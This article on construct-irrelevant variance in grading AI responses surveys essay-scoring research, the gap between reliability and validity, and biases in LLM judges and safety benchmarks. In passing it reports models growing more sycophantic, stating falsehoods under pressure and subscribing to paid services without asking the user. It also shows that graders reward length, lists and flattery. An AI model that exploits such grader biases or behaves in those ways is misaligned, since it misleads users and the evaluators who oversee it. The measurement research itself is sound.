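# Construct-irrelevant variance in human and model grading of AI honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness

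## What construct-irrelevant variance is and why graded scores contain it

Construct-irrelevant variance is a term from educational measurement for systematic differences in scores that come from something other than the quality the scores should measure. For example, if someone copies out an essay twice, once in good handwriting and once in poor, both copies should get the same grade for the quality of the writing. But teachers tend to give the neat copy more points, and they do it too consistently for the gap to be chance.

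The same problem affects AI evaluation. Developers and outside evaluators often have people or other language models grade how helpful, honest and harmless a system's answers are. Those grades can depend on surface features, meaning properties of a response's presentation such as length, formatting, tone or stated confidence. A model can then score higher on honesty than another because it writes more smoothly.

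### Handwriting, spelling and type

Graham, Harris and Hebert (2011), in *It Is More Than Just the Message*, trace the research back to an experiment that James published in 1927. James asked teachers to grade the writing quality of four average compositions by high-school seniors, two in good handwriting and two in poor. He waited two months to dull the teachers' memory of their first grades, then had them grade the compositions again with the legibility of two papers reversed. Legibility made a difference of 9 points between papers of similar quality.

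Graham and colleagues then pooled the later experiments, from 17 papers. In nearly all of them, researchers made two or more versions of a student's paper with identical content and gave them to teachers, trainee teachers or college instructors to score. Across nine comparisons, less legible handwriting lowered the score by an average of 0.76 standard deviations (a standard deviation is a typical distance between a score and the mean). The penalty was much larger for schoolchildren's papers than for college students'. The last column below gives the range in which a paper from the exact middle of the class would land.

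| Change to the paper | Comparisons | Average effect, in standard deviations | 95% interval | New rank of a 50th-percentile paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor handwriting, school-age writers | 5 | −1.03 | −1.29 to −0.76 | 10th to 22nd percentile |
| Poor handwriting, college writers | 4 | −0.39 | −0.75 to −0.04 | 23rd to 48th |
| Spelling errors | 5 | −0.38 | −0.56 to −0.20 | 29th to 42nd |
| Grammar errors | 5 | −0.56 | −0.77 to −0.36 | 22nd to 36th |
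| Typed instead of handwritten | 7 | −0.48 | −0.64 to −0.32 | 26th to 37th |

Spelling and grammar are part of good writing, so it is reasonable to lower a grade for errors in them when the grade is for writing. But in four of the five spelling comparisons and three of the five grammar comparisons, the scorers were supposed to grade the content of the answer, and misspelled words do not make an answer about history less correct.

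Typed copies scored about half a standard deviation lower than the handwritten originals, even though they contained the same errors and were easier to read. Scorers in an earlier unpublished study said they gave handwritten papers the benefit of the doubt and expected typed work to be polished, which may explain the difference. A surface feature can therefore affect scores through the grader's expectations as well as through the effort of reading, and the direction of its effect is hard to guess in advance.

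This literature is small. Fewer than a third of the experiments assigned scorers or papers strictly at random, but the average effect in those that did was similar (−0.44, versus −0.49 in the rest). Nobody had established how many errors it takes before scores start to drop. Ordinary training in applying a rubric (the written grading criteria) did not remove the effects, but in one experiment, extra training about the bias itself nearly eliminated the penalty for typed papers (−0.03).

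### Constructs, validity and the two ways a score can miss

A construct is the quality that a score is meant to measure, such as honesty, anxiety or knowledge of history. Evaluators cannot observe a construct directly, so they score answers and infer something about the construct from the scores.

Samuel Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) gives the standard account of when that inference is sound. On this account, validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test itself. If a grader gives high marks to every courteous refusal, its scores could be a valid measure of courtesy and still a poor measure of harmlessness. Calling such a grader "validated" makes no sense without naming the conclusion to be drawn from its scores, so a published score needs an argument that supports its interpretation.

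Messick names two major threats to a valid interpretation. Construct underrepresentation occurs when an assessment is too narrow and leaves out important parts of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when an assessment is too broad, so that its scores also reflect other qualities or the method of testing. Messick describes this as "excess reliable variance", where "reliable" means that the variance repeats. A teacher who dislikes bad handwriting will still dislike it next week, but a slip of attention will probably not recur on the same paper.

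Irrelevant variance can make scores too low or too high. Irrelevant difficulty lowers some people's scores, as when a science test is written in such hard prose that weak readers miss questions even though they know the science. Irrelevant easiness raises scores, as when the format of a question gives away the answer.

In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) provide a modern counterpart to the handwriting experiments and an example of irrelevant difficulty. They wrote correct answers to 60 questions in mathematics, programming and essay writing, then rewrote each answer three times, once with grammar errors, once in casual language and once in phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, scored all the versions from 1 to 10. The instructions told the models not to penalise grammar, style or informal English.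 Casual wording still lowered essay scores by 1.90 points with Llama and 1.20 with Qwen, and non-native phrasing lowered them by 1.35 and 0.90. In mathematics and programming, the penalties were mostly close to zero.

One weakness is that the human reference scores applied to the questions, not to each rewritten version. The claim that the casual essays were as well argued as the formal ones therefore depends on how carefully Jadhav and colleagues rewrote them. It is safer to assume that rewriting preserved the substance of a line of algebra than that of an argumentative essay, where a change of wording can easily change the argument.

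*Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) cites an example of irrelevant easiness. An automated essay scorer's grades rose by an average of 0.93 points, on a scale from 1 to 6, when researchers appended a second copy of each essay, which added length but no new content.

Walsh and Ivan's own scorer did not reward repetition, though. It used GPT-5-series models to pick out relevant features of short answers about teamwork, ethics and similar skills, and a statistical formula to weigh those features. Pasting in a second copy of the answer lowered the average score from 3.11 to 2.82 on a five-point scale. Random typing errors in 30% of all characters, enough to make a sentence barely legible, lowered it only to 2.98. These results come from one system, and both authors work for the company that runs the test. Still, they suggest that the size of the problem varies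 a lot between graders, and that a bad result for one grader is weak evidence about another.

An honesty evaluation underrepresents its construct if it consists entirely of factual questions and scores each answer as true or false. A model could get full marks while misleading people through its choice of which true things to mention, or while claiming far more certainty than it has. A grader can also miss a construct that the questions do cover. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven model graders with small edits to responses. Graders with similarly good records of ignoring irrelevant edits kept their verdict after 94.5% of those edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that altered the construct itself. Their consistency therefore comes partly from failing to detect changes.

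Both threats can affect the same score, and Messick thinks they always do to some degree. Messick also concedes that people will argue about what counts as irrelevant. Skill at communicating mathematical ideas seems irrelevant in a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is a legitimate part of a broader construct that American mathematics teachers call "mathematical power". Similarly, whether the length of an AI response is irrelevant depends on how the evaluator defines helpfulness.

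### How people and models grade AI responses

The three constructs here are helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Roughly, a response is helpful if it does what the user needs. It is honest if it conveys what the system has good grounds to believe, with no more certainty than those grounds support. It is harmless if it avoids contributing to injury, crime or other damage. Grading any of them takes judgment. A program can check whether code runs, but no comparable test can show whether an answer about a medical symptom was suitably cautious, so a person or a model has to read it and decide.

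Sometimes the grader is a person: a paid rater, a subject expert, or a member of the public voting on a leaderboard. Increasingly it is a language model that is given instructions and a response to score, known as a model grader, "LLM judge" or "autograder". Yagubyan (2026) notes in *The Coin Flip Judge?* that model graders now rank the outputs of other models, help to train reward models and fill public leaderboards. A reward model is a more specialised grader. Developers train it on many earlier judgments to score any new response with a number, and then train a language model to produce responses that get high scores. If the reward model overvalues a surface feature, this training will tend to produce more of that feature.

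A grader may score each response separately, say from 1 to 10, or choose the better of two. Comparing two responses directly cancels out the grader's severity, which is the tendency to score everything lower or higher than other graders do. It does not cancel out differences in style between the responses, so if they are about equally good, the grader may choose mostly on style.

Yagubyan compared scoring responses individually with choosing between pairs, using 29 questions and two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, as graders. Each question came with two responses chosen to be similar in quality, and each grader judged every pair 50 times and scored every response on its own 50 times. The average gap between the scores of paired responses was 0.19 points for one grader and 0.36 for the other on a ten-point scale, and was not statistically significant overall. When the same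 graders had to choose, they often picked a winner anyway. On average, 13.6% of the choices went against the grader's own majority verdict on that question. GPT-4o-mini also favoured whichever response came first on 21 of the 29 questions. Presentation order is clearly irrelevant to quality, and it can affect only the paired format. These are older, small models judging near-ties, so the exact rates may not carry over to current graders or to easier comparisons.

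In either format, a rubric can describe the construct in general terms or break it into a checklist. A checklist leaves less room for the grader's taste, but the remaining errors can still be systematic. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) built short science answers for which the correct verdict on every checklist item was known by construction. Where a required claim was missing, the answer often had a sentence on a related point instead. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded 180 of these answers against ten items each. It credited 10.4% of the missing claims and rejected 0.1% of the claims that were present. Nearly all its errors gave credit for missing claims, and a few checklist items accounted for a large share of them.

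### Why repeated grading does not remove the irrelevant part

A natural response to an imperfect grader is to grade everything several times and take the average. This works well against random error and does nothing about irrelevant variance. To see why, write the score that response $p$ receives on grading $r$ as

$$X_{pr} = C_p + I_p + E_{pr}$$

where $C_p$ is the part due to the construct, $I_p$ is the part due to irrelevant features, and $E_{pr}$ is random error. Only the error carries the index $r$, because only the error changes from one grading to the next. The response keeps its formatting, and the grader keeps its liking for that formatting.

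The variance of scores across a large set of responses is their average squared distance from the mean. If the three parts of a score are independent of one another, their variances add up to the total variance. For example, if the construct contributes 50, the irrelevant part 30 and random error 20, the total is 100.

Reliability is the share of the variance that repeats from one grading to the next. Here it is (50 + 30)/100 = 0.80, which many evaluators would consider respectable. The construct's share is only 50/100 = 0.50. Averaging $n$ gradings divides the error variance by $n$ and leaves the other two parts alone:

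| Gradings averaged | Construct | Irrelevant part | Random error | Reliability | Construct's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 50 | 30 | 5 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 50 | 30 | 1.25 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| No limit | 50 | 30 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.625 |

With four gradings, reliability rises to 0.94, but the construct's share reaches only 0.59. That share cannot exceed 0.625, however many gradings the evaluator adds, because every grading contains the same irrelevant part.

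The gap matters when an evaluator uses the scores to pick the better of two responses. Suppose that all three parts follow normal distributions, and that the evaluator draws two responses at random and averages four gradings of each. A second round of four gradings of each would put the two responses in the same order about 89% of the time, but the response with the higher average would be the better one only about 78% of the time. An evaluator who checked only whether the ranking replicated would overestimate how often the higher-scoring response is better.

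(Independence is a simplification. If better responses also tend to have more of the irrelevant feature, the total variance gains a term for the overlap, and there is no longer a single clean way to divide the credit.)

This is the difference between reliability and validity. The US National Research Council's 1999 chapter *Tests as Measurements* explains that reliability concerns whether a test measures *something* consistently, and validity concerns what that something is. The two are easy to confuse. Yagubyan, for instance, calculates a reliability coefficient from repeated scores and describes it as the proportion of variance due to genuine differences in quality. In the example above, that coefficient would be 0.80, but 30 of the 80 points of repeating variance would have nothing to do with quality.

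Even more elaborate statistics cannot separate grader error from real differences between responses using one grader's scores alone. Zhu points out that with one grader and one prompt, nothing about the grader varies, so a consistent error about a response looks exactly like a property of that response. Zhu demonstrates this with KR-20, a standard coefficient for how consistently the items of a checklist rank the responses. KR-20 was 0.5223 on Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and 0.5231 on the error-free verdicts. In simulations with a fixed grader error rate, changing only how much the responses differed moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68. To learn about the grader, an evaluator needs either responses with known correct grades or deliberate variation in the grader or its instructions.

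Using several graders is one way to introduce such variation. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for language models in the German public sector, compared the spread of scores when one model grader repeated its grading with the spread across three model graders. The spread across graders was two to four times as large, so most of the disagreement was systematic.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) gives a fuller breakdown for essays from ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000. Differences between essays and their prompts contributed a variance of 14,552, differences in graders' severity 4,048, graders' individual reactions to particular essays 3,471, and repeat gradings 1,877. Someone who used only one of these graders could not detect its severity, because it shifts every essay's score equally. Based on the other three figures, that person would find a reliability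 of about 0.91, although only about 0.73 of that variance reflects differences on which the graders agree. The construct's share could be lower still, because the 0.73 includes the effect of the essay prompts and any preference that all the graders share, such as one for polished style.

Construct-irrelevant variance does the most damage when it affects some of the compared systems more than others. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) documents a case from a study of AI agents working in a team. The researchers wanted to count falsehoods that the agents asserted, but their model grader flagged any statement incompatible with the facts, so it also penalized agents for honestly reporting a teammate's mistake. These miscounts were correlated with the experimental condition, so they biased the comparison between conditions instead of just adding noise.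 A more capable grader would not have fixed the problem, since the labels of three capable models reproduced the error under the original scoring method.

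## Defining the construct and deciding which features are irrelevant

Whether a feature of a response is irrelevant depends on the construct, as the example of communication skill in a mathematics test showed. Bullet points do not make an answer more honest, but they can make repair instructions much easier to follow. Messick calls the question of what counts as irrelevant "tricky and contentious". Even after the construct is chosen, the claim that a feature is irrelevant needs evidence and argument.

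Whether a feature is irrelevant also depends on how the score will be used. Hard prose is a flaw in a test of scientific knowledge. But if an employer uses the score only to predict who will do well in a job that involves both science and heavy reading, Messick counts reading skill as relevant.

### A procedure for classifying features

An evaluator can do most of this work before any grading starts:

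1. Write the construct down in a sentence or two, including what it leaves out. For example, a definition of honesty might leave out whether the system's beliefs are true.
2. State the use of the score. A clinic that wants an assistant to answer patients' questions needs a different kind of helpfulness from a company that wants one to write code.
3. List the surface features that vary between responses. Reading a few dozen responses on which graders disagreed is a good way to find features that nobody had thought of.
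4. Classify each feature as relevant, irrelevant or disputed, and write down the reason.

Step 4 can be done by imagining two responses that differ only in the feature, and a well-informed person who cares only about the construct. The feature is relevant if that person would have a reason to prefer one of the responses, and irrelevant if not. It is disputed if informed people would disagree, or if the answer changes from one question to the next. It is best to write down the reasons before seeing any scores, because it is tempting to call a feature irrelevant after learning that a favoured model lacks it.

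The table below applies this test to seven features, using the rough definitions of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness from the previous section. An evaluator with other definitions could reasonably fill in some cells differently.

| Feature | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Disputed: extra words can add needed content or waste the reader's time | Irrelevant, unless brevity leaves out something and so misleads | Irrelevant: the danger lies in the content |
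| Formatting | Disputed: it can make steps easier to follow or just look tidy | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| Stated confidence | Disputed: users need to know how far to rely on an answer, but a firm tone alone adds nothing | Relevant: it should match the system's grounds | Disputed: false certainty about a medicine can injure someone, but on most topics it cannot |
| Hedging | Disputed: a caveat can inform or clutter | Relevant: it should reflect real uncertainty | Disputed: a warning can prevent an injury, but a disclaimer does not make dangerous instructions safe |
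| Apology | Irrelevant: it does none of the task | Irrelevant, though admitting a specific error is relevant content | Irrelevant: a refusal is equally safe without one |
| Warmth | Disputed: it matters for emotional support but not for debugging | Irrelevant | Disputed: coldness can hurt a person in crisis, but friendliness does not offset dangerous content |
| Citations | Relevant if the reader can use them to check the answer | Disputed: a real source shows grounds, an invented one is a falsehood | Irrelevant |

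Several of these disputes arise because one word covers both a piece of information and a manner of writing. "Hedging", for example, covers both specific statements of uncertainty and stock disclaimers. "I don't know whether this dose is safe for children" is useful to a parent and may prevent an injury, but a reminder under every answer that everyone is different is no use to the parent and prevents no injuries. The evaluator can therefore treat the first kind of hedging as content and the second as surface. Stated confidence can likewise be divided into how much certainty the system states and how forceful its prose is. For citations, the evaluator can separate having references from having references that exist and support the claim. A grader that cannot open the sources can only tell that references are present.

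Other disputes depend on how the score will be used. Warmth is part of the help a grieving user wants, and a table is useless to someone who hears the answer read aloud. Where neither method settles the dispute, the evaluator can calculate the scores with the feature classified as relevant and again as irrelevant, and see whether the conclusion changes.

### The dispute over length

Length is the hardest case, and researchers who study essay scoring have argued about it for years. Some think length is a fair sign of quality, because a writer needs space to develop an argument. Others think it biases raters, who give credit for bulk.

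The argument became public in 2005, when the SAT, a US college admissions test, added a 25-minute essay. Les Perelman, who directed undergraduate writing at MIT, reviewed more than 50 sample essays that the College Board, the test's owner, had released (Salon, 2005). In *New SAT*, an article for the Los Angeles Times, he wrote that longer essays consistently scored higher, and that one could guess an essay's score from its length "even from across a room".

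Perelman also objected that the official guide told scorers to overlook factual errors, such as a claim that the American Revolution began in 1842. This is an objection to the construct, the College Board's definition of good writing. Scorers who followed the guide were applying that definition correctly, so more consistent scoring would not have resolved the disagreement.

College Board researchers Kobrin, Deng and Shaw replied with a larger sample in *Does Quantity Equal Quality?* They analysed 2,820 SAT essays and found a correlation of 0.62 between word count and score. Word count explained 39% of the variance in scores, a large share but much less than Perelman suggested. They argued that developing a point of view takes a certain length and that scorers properly give credit for development. They also cited a 220-word essay that received 11 points out of 12, when the average essay had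 290 words.

One of their own findings is harder to reconcile with this defence. Essays that reached a second page scored higher than those that did not, and some of the gap remained after adjusting for word count (7.2 points versus 6.5). When two essays have the same number of words, handwriting and spacing mostly determine whether they reach a second page, so better-developed content is unlikely to explain the remaining gap. Large handwriting may be easier to read, but that would also be irrelevant to the quality of the writing.

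Perelman's later chapter, *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, compared essays written under different time limits. Length predicted 40–60% of the variance in scores when students had 25 minutes, about 20% when they had an hour, and 10% or less when they had 72 hours. Perelman concludes that length matters largely because the format is rushed. This is plausible, but the comparison does not show that scorers stopped caring about length when students had more time. Longer assignments usually specify a word range, and if nearly all essays fall within it, differences in length can explain little of the variance in scores.

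Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?*, tried to distinguish between the two views with two studies. The first used 2,389 essays that German and Swiss secondary-school students wrote in English in 30 minutes. Trained raters had scored them from 0 to 5 for the TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. The researchers also had four indicators of each student's English: school grade, reading comprehension, listening comprehension and confidence in writing. If length is just a sign of ability, it should add little to the prediction of essay scores once these indicators are known.

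Proficiency and background variables explained 38% of the variance in scores, and adding essay length raised this to 62%. Proficient students wrote longer essays, but the correlation was only moderate (0.36). Fleckenstein and colleagues read this as some evidence of bias. However, none of the four indicators directly measures the ability to build an argument in writing, so length may have stood in for that skill.

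The second study was an experiment. The researchers chose 45 of the essays so that short, medium and long ones were equally common at each of three expert scores. They then asked 84 trainee teachers to score nine essays each with the same rubric. Since length had no relation to the expert score in this set, any effect of length on the trainees' scores would suggest bias. The trainees turned out to prefer shorter essays, particularly among the weak ones:

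| Experts' score | Trainees' average, short essays | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.33 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| 3 | 3.04 | 3.15 | 2.85 |
| 4 | 3.95 | 3.58 | 3.76 |

This could mean that the trainees were biased against length. Fleckenstein and colleagues suggest that language teachers may associate longer texts with more mistakes. It could also mean that the experts were biased in favor of length. If they gave extra credit for length, then a long essay they scored 2 must have been worse in other respects than a short essay they scored 2, and an unbiased reader would prefer the short one. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations because it used the experts' scores as its measure of quality.

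Fleckenstein and colleagues think it implausible that novices were less biased than highly trained raters, and conclude that rewarding length is to some degree appropriate. They add that the right degree depends on the genre. An argumentative essay needs room, but an email should be short. Their conclusion relies on the experts' training, but that training can't show that rewarding length is appropriate if it taught the experts to value length.

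Validating a model grader by its agreement with people has the same problem, because high agreement does not show that the grader measures the construct. Perelman quotes developers of an automated essay scorer who acknowledge that a program that considers only length can agree with human scorers almost as well as those scorers agree with each other.

A long essay written in 25 minutes is evidence of a student's fluency, because each extra sentence takes work. This argument for rewarding length does not transfer well to AI, since a language model can produce another 300 words with very little extra computation. Graders still often favour longer AI responses, and whether this is a mistake depends on why longer responses score higher.

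### Three ways length can be connected with a score

Suppose that across a large set of responses, each extra 100 words is associated with a score 0.6 points higher. At least three processes could contribute to this association.

A response may be longer because it contains more useful content. If the extra words include a step that the user would otherwise have missed, the longer response is better and deserves its higher score. Correcting for length in that case would penalize completeness.

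Length may accompany quality without causing it. For example, more capable models might both write more and reason better. Length and grades would then be correlated even if length had no effect on the grader. Again the grader needs no correction, but a developer who saw the correlation and trained a model to write more would gain nothing. To remove this part of the correlation, an evaluator can compare longer and shorter responses from the same model.

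Alternatively, length may sway the grader directly, because a longer answer looks like more effort. Only this process produces construct-irrelevant variance. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Intervention*, a textbook chapter on causal models of AI evaluation, draws such variance as an arrow that reaches the score without passing through the ability of interest. The remedy is to change the grader or its instructions, or to subtract only the effect of this arrow.

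All three can operate at once. If they contribute 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 points per 100 words, the correct deduction is 0.1 points per 100 words. An evaluator who fitted a straight line to scores and lengths and removed the whole slope would deduct 0.6, which would penalize good responses for being complete. Regression adjustment has to avoid this error, and that requires more information than the correlation between length and score.

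Kobrin and colleagues recommended writing essays on the same topic with the same examples, "differing only in length", and comparing their scores. Padding a response without adding content tests whether length alone affects the grader's score. Adding a useful step tests whether the grader rewards better content. A grader should pass both tests, since one that ignored every change in length might also be ignoring what the extra words contain.

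### General capability as a source of safety scores

Irrelevant variance can come from a model's general capability, meaning its broad knowledge and reasoning, as well as from presentation. This capability can raise or lower the model's scores for honesty and harmlessness.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made the first large attempt to measure this. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and calculated each model's capability score using the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This combination captured about 71% of the variance in the test scores. They then calculated the rank correlation between capability and each safety benchmark, where 1 means that both put the models in the same order and −1 means that the orders are reversed.

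About half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. The correlation was 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests moral knowledge. Tests of behaviour could correlate negatively with capability. The correlation was −0.67 for avoiding sycophancy, because more capable models were more sycophantic. Ren and colleagues warned that developers could present ordinary capability gains as safety progress, which they called "safetywashing".

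Their clearest example concerns calibration, which is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Researchers often measure it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the model's stated probability and the outcome. Lower is better. If $c$ is the stated confidence in an answer and $a(c)$ is the share of answers given with that confidence that are correct, the score splits into two parts:

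$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[(a(c)-c)^2\right]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[a(c)(1-a(c))\right]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

A weak model that states 60% confidence in every answer and gets 60% right is perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24, where the first term is the calibration part. A stronger model that states 100% confidence in every answer and gets 85% right is overconfident, but it has a better Brier score of 0.0225 + 0.1275 = 0.15. As a measure of honesty about uncertainty, the Brier score ranks these two models the wrong way round. Across the chat models that Ren and colleagues tested, the Brier score's correlation with accuracy was 0.96, compared with 0.20 for a measure based on the calibration part alone.

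A high correlation with capability, like a correlation with length, does not prove that a benchmark is invalid. Knowledge of drug interactions helps a model avoid dangerous advice, so it is relevant if harmlessness includes avoiding accidental harm. Ren and colleagues accept that a benchmark can measure a real safety property and still correlate with capability. In such cases, they recommend that researchers work on problems that better models will not solve anyway.

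Later studies show that the result depends heavily on what researchers count as safety. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) scores honesty separately from accuracy by testing whether models state falsehoods under pressure. Across 27 models, training compute correlated at 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. An evaluator who measured honesty by accuracy would therefore have gotten the direction of the trend wrong.

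In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 that gave usable rankings. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with others of their own kind, although the correlation was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. Accuracy on the BBQ benchmark, a widely reported measure of bias, behaved more like a reasoning test. In a typical BBQ question, a man and a woman both go to the gym, and the model is asked which one is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model can get this wrong because it relies on a stereotype or because it reasons badly, and the accuracy score doesn't distinguish between the two errors.

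Desai and colleagues also found that, among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted similar model rankings better than a shared concept did. Model-graded benchmarks in particular tended to agree with one another. Format and concept overlap in this set, so exactly how much each contributes is uncertain, but agreement between two model-graded benchmarks may come partly from the grading.

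For AI agents, which act as well as write text, inability can look like safety. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight phone-operating agents at moments when the next tap could be unsafe, such as when a subscription page appears while the agent is trying to download a song. An agent could take the safe action (ask the user before paying), take the unsafe one (subscribe), or do nothing useful. One agent, AutoGLM 9B, avoided the unsafe action in 90.5% of cases, but it took the safe action in only 19.0% and did nothing useful in 71.5%. Its harmlessness might well disappear if it became better at operating a phone.

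Greater ability did not guarantee safe choices. Claude Opus 4.6 and MobileAgent 3.5 had almost the same success rate on ordinary phone tasks (53.0% and 52.8%), but Claude Opus 4.6 chose the safe action in 57.9% of cases and MobileAgent 3.5 in only 15.9%.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found a similar ambiguity in AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks on which a failed attempt counts as safe. They also show that these correlations can be unstable. Across 21 models, scores on two knowledge tests had a correlation of −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. Across 40 models the correlation was −0.16, though the difference could be due to chance. Correlations also varied with the metric. On a benchmark where models label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe, the correlation with one knowledge test was 0.71 for accuracy averaged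 over both kinds of record and 0.16 for accuracy on the safe records alone.

Results for more recent models are also mixed. On *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test about human rights in everyday life, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 for capability and 0.09 points lower for avoiding harm. On *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long computer tasks, models that followed instructions better were generally safer. That benchmark leaves failed runs out of its safety rate so that they don't count as safe. No general correction for capability works for every safety score. An evaluator has to measure how capability and safety are related for the benchmark and models at hand, and then argue whether that relationship is relevant.

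### Removing too much

Removing every feature that could cause irrelevant variance would make grades less sensitive to style, but it would also cause construct underrepresentation. Suppose an evaluator converted all responses to plain text, cut them to the same length, made their tone neutral and removed their hedges. Graders need the hedges to score honesty, because they show how much certainty the system claimed. To score the helpfulness of repair instructions, graders also need to see the numbered steps, since users will have to follow them.

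The same risk applies to capability. Ren and colleagues recommend designing safety benchmarks that do not correlate with capability, which makes sense for a developer who wants to know whether a safety technique adds anything. But someone who kept only such benchmarks could end up with no test of whether a model notices a subtle danger, because noticing it takes knowledge. A hospital needs that test to find out whether an assistant will hurt patients.

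Measuring capability separately is often better than subtracting it. Tang and colleagues do this by reporting safe actions, unsafe actions and failures to act as three numbers. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, pairs risky tasks with a "capability twin", which can supply the permission or resources that the risky version lacks. An agent that completes the twin has shown that it can do the work, so if it causes no harm in the risky version, inability is a less likely explanation. Similarly, a benchmark that gives credit for refusing harmful requests should include harmless ones. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a chapter on adversarial testing, points out that a model that refuses everything sensitive would otherwise look robust. Desai and colleagues found that models with better scores for refusing harmful requests tended to do worse on benchmarks for needless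 refusals.

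## Helpfulness scores: length, formatting and familiar style

Lists, headings and longer explanations can make an answer more helpful, so a grader may be right to reward them. Comparing the grader's choices with people's is one way to look for mistakes. Researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University did this in *Auditing the Judge*, a November 2026 preprint, and then edited answers to measure how strongly particular features affected the grader.

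### What people and model graders reward

The researchers began with pairs of answers where people preferred one and model graders preferred the other. They derived features automatically from these disagreements instead of starting from a list of known biases. EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026) reports that they used 1,830 cases of unanimous mismatch from five public preference datasets.

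To measure how strongly each feature influenced graders, the researchers took pairs of answers on which people and graders had agreed. They changed the feature in an answer and counted how often the grader reversed its verdict. A reversal is more suspicious in these pairs than in disputed ones because people had supported the original verdict.

| Feature changed | Average share of verdicts reversed |
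|---|---|
| Comprehensive list | 28.6% |
| Focus on implementation | 19.6% |
| Professional tone | 15.4% |
| Technical jargon | 8.3% |
| Narrative structure | 7.9% |

The average across all five features is 16.0%, not the 28.6% that EconoTimes gives in its summary. In its detailed figures, 28.6% is the result for lists alone. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, reversed 39.4% of its verdicts when answers became comprehensive lists. In a separate set of cases, it reversed 36.6% when the length changed.

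Some of these reversals may be correct. An answer that focuses on implementation may tell the user how to carry out a suggestion, which is often what the user needs. A comprehensive list may contain more items as well as more bullet points. The lower rates are also hard to interpret without the grader's noise floor, which is how often it changes its verdict when given the same input again. Yagubyan's small graders, for example, sometimes changed their verdicts on close calls even when nothing had been edited.

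The method finds features from disagreements between people and models, so it will also tend to miss any bias they share.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared human and model judgments of answers edited for length, list structure, jargon, flattery of the user or vagueness, with 100 questions for each feature. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared these two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, because any rewriting can change a text in unintended ways. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Four reward models and three model graders (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) judged the same pairs.

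Overall, the models contradicted the human majority in 39.4% of cases, but the gap varied a lot by feature:

- **Lists:** The models chose the list in 89.5% of pairs. People liked lists too, so the reward models contradicted them only about 15% of the time.
- **Jargon:** The reward models contradicted people in more than half of the pairs.
- **Vagueness:** The reward models also contradicted people in more than half of these pairs, where one answer made many general claims and the other made a few specific ones. This was one of the two features on which the model graders differed most from people.
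- **Length:** The models chose the wordier answer in 60.1% of pairs. This was the other feature on which the model graders differed most from people.
- **Flattery:** The model graders chose the answer that flattered the user about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

The result for lists seems to conflict with *Auditing the Judge*, where lists had the strongest effect of any feature derived from disagreements with people, because the two studies measured different things. A reversal rate measures how often a grader's verdict changes after an edit. It doesn't measure whether people would agree with the new verdict, and Bharadwaj and colleagues' results suggest that people would often prefer the list too. GPT-4o's reversal rate of 39.4% is therefore evidence that lists affect its verdicts, but it is not an error rate.

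Human preferences for presentation can be mistaken too. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both people and model graders. A fake reference makes an answer less helpful because readers who try to check it waste their time. Agreement between people and models therefore doesn't justify a higher score for an answer with fake references.

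Chen and colleagues provide broader evidence that human votes track presentation. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of answer pairs with human votes, predictors that used only the surface form of the two answers reproduced 67.4% of the votes. A grader could therefore agree with many of the votes without assessing the content, although better answers may also be better presented.

### Why findings on length conflict

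The largest recent audit found almost no effect of length. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 graders, some released as recently as March 2026. Across 2,391 pairs from MT-Bench, the correlation between the difference in length and the grader's verdict was below 0.011 for every grader. They concluded that evaluators using standard pairwise rubrics no longer need to treat length bias as a main concern, but warned that the result might not hold for other rubrics and tasks.

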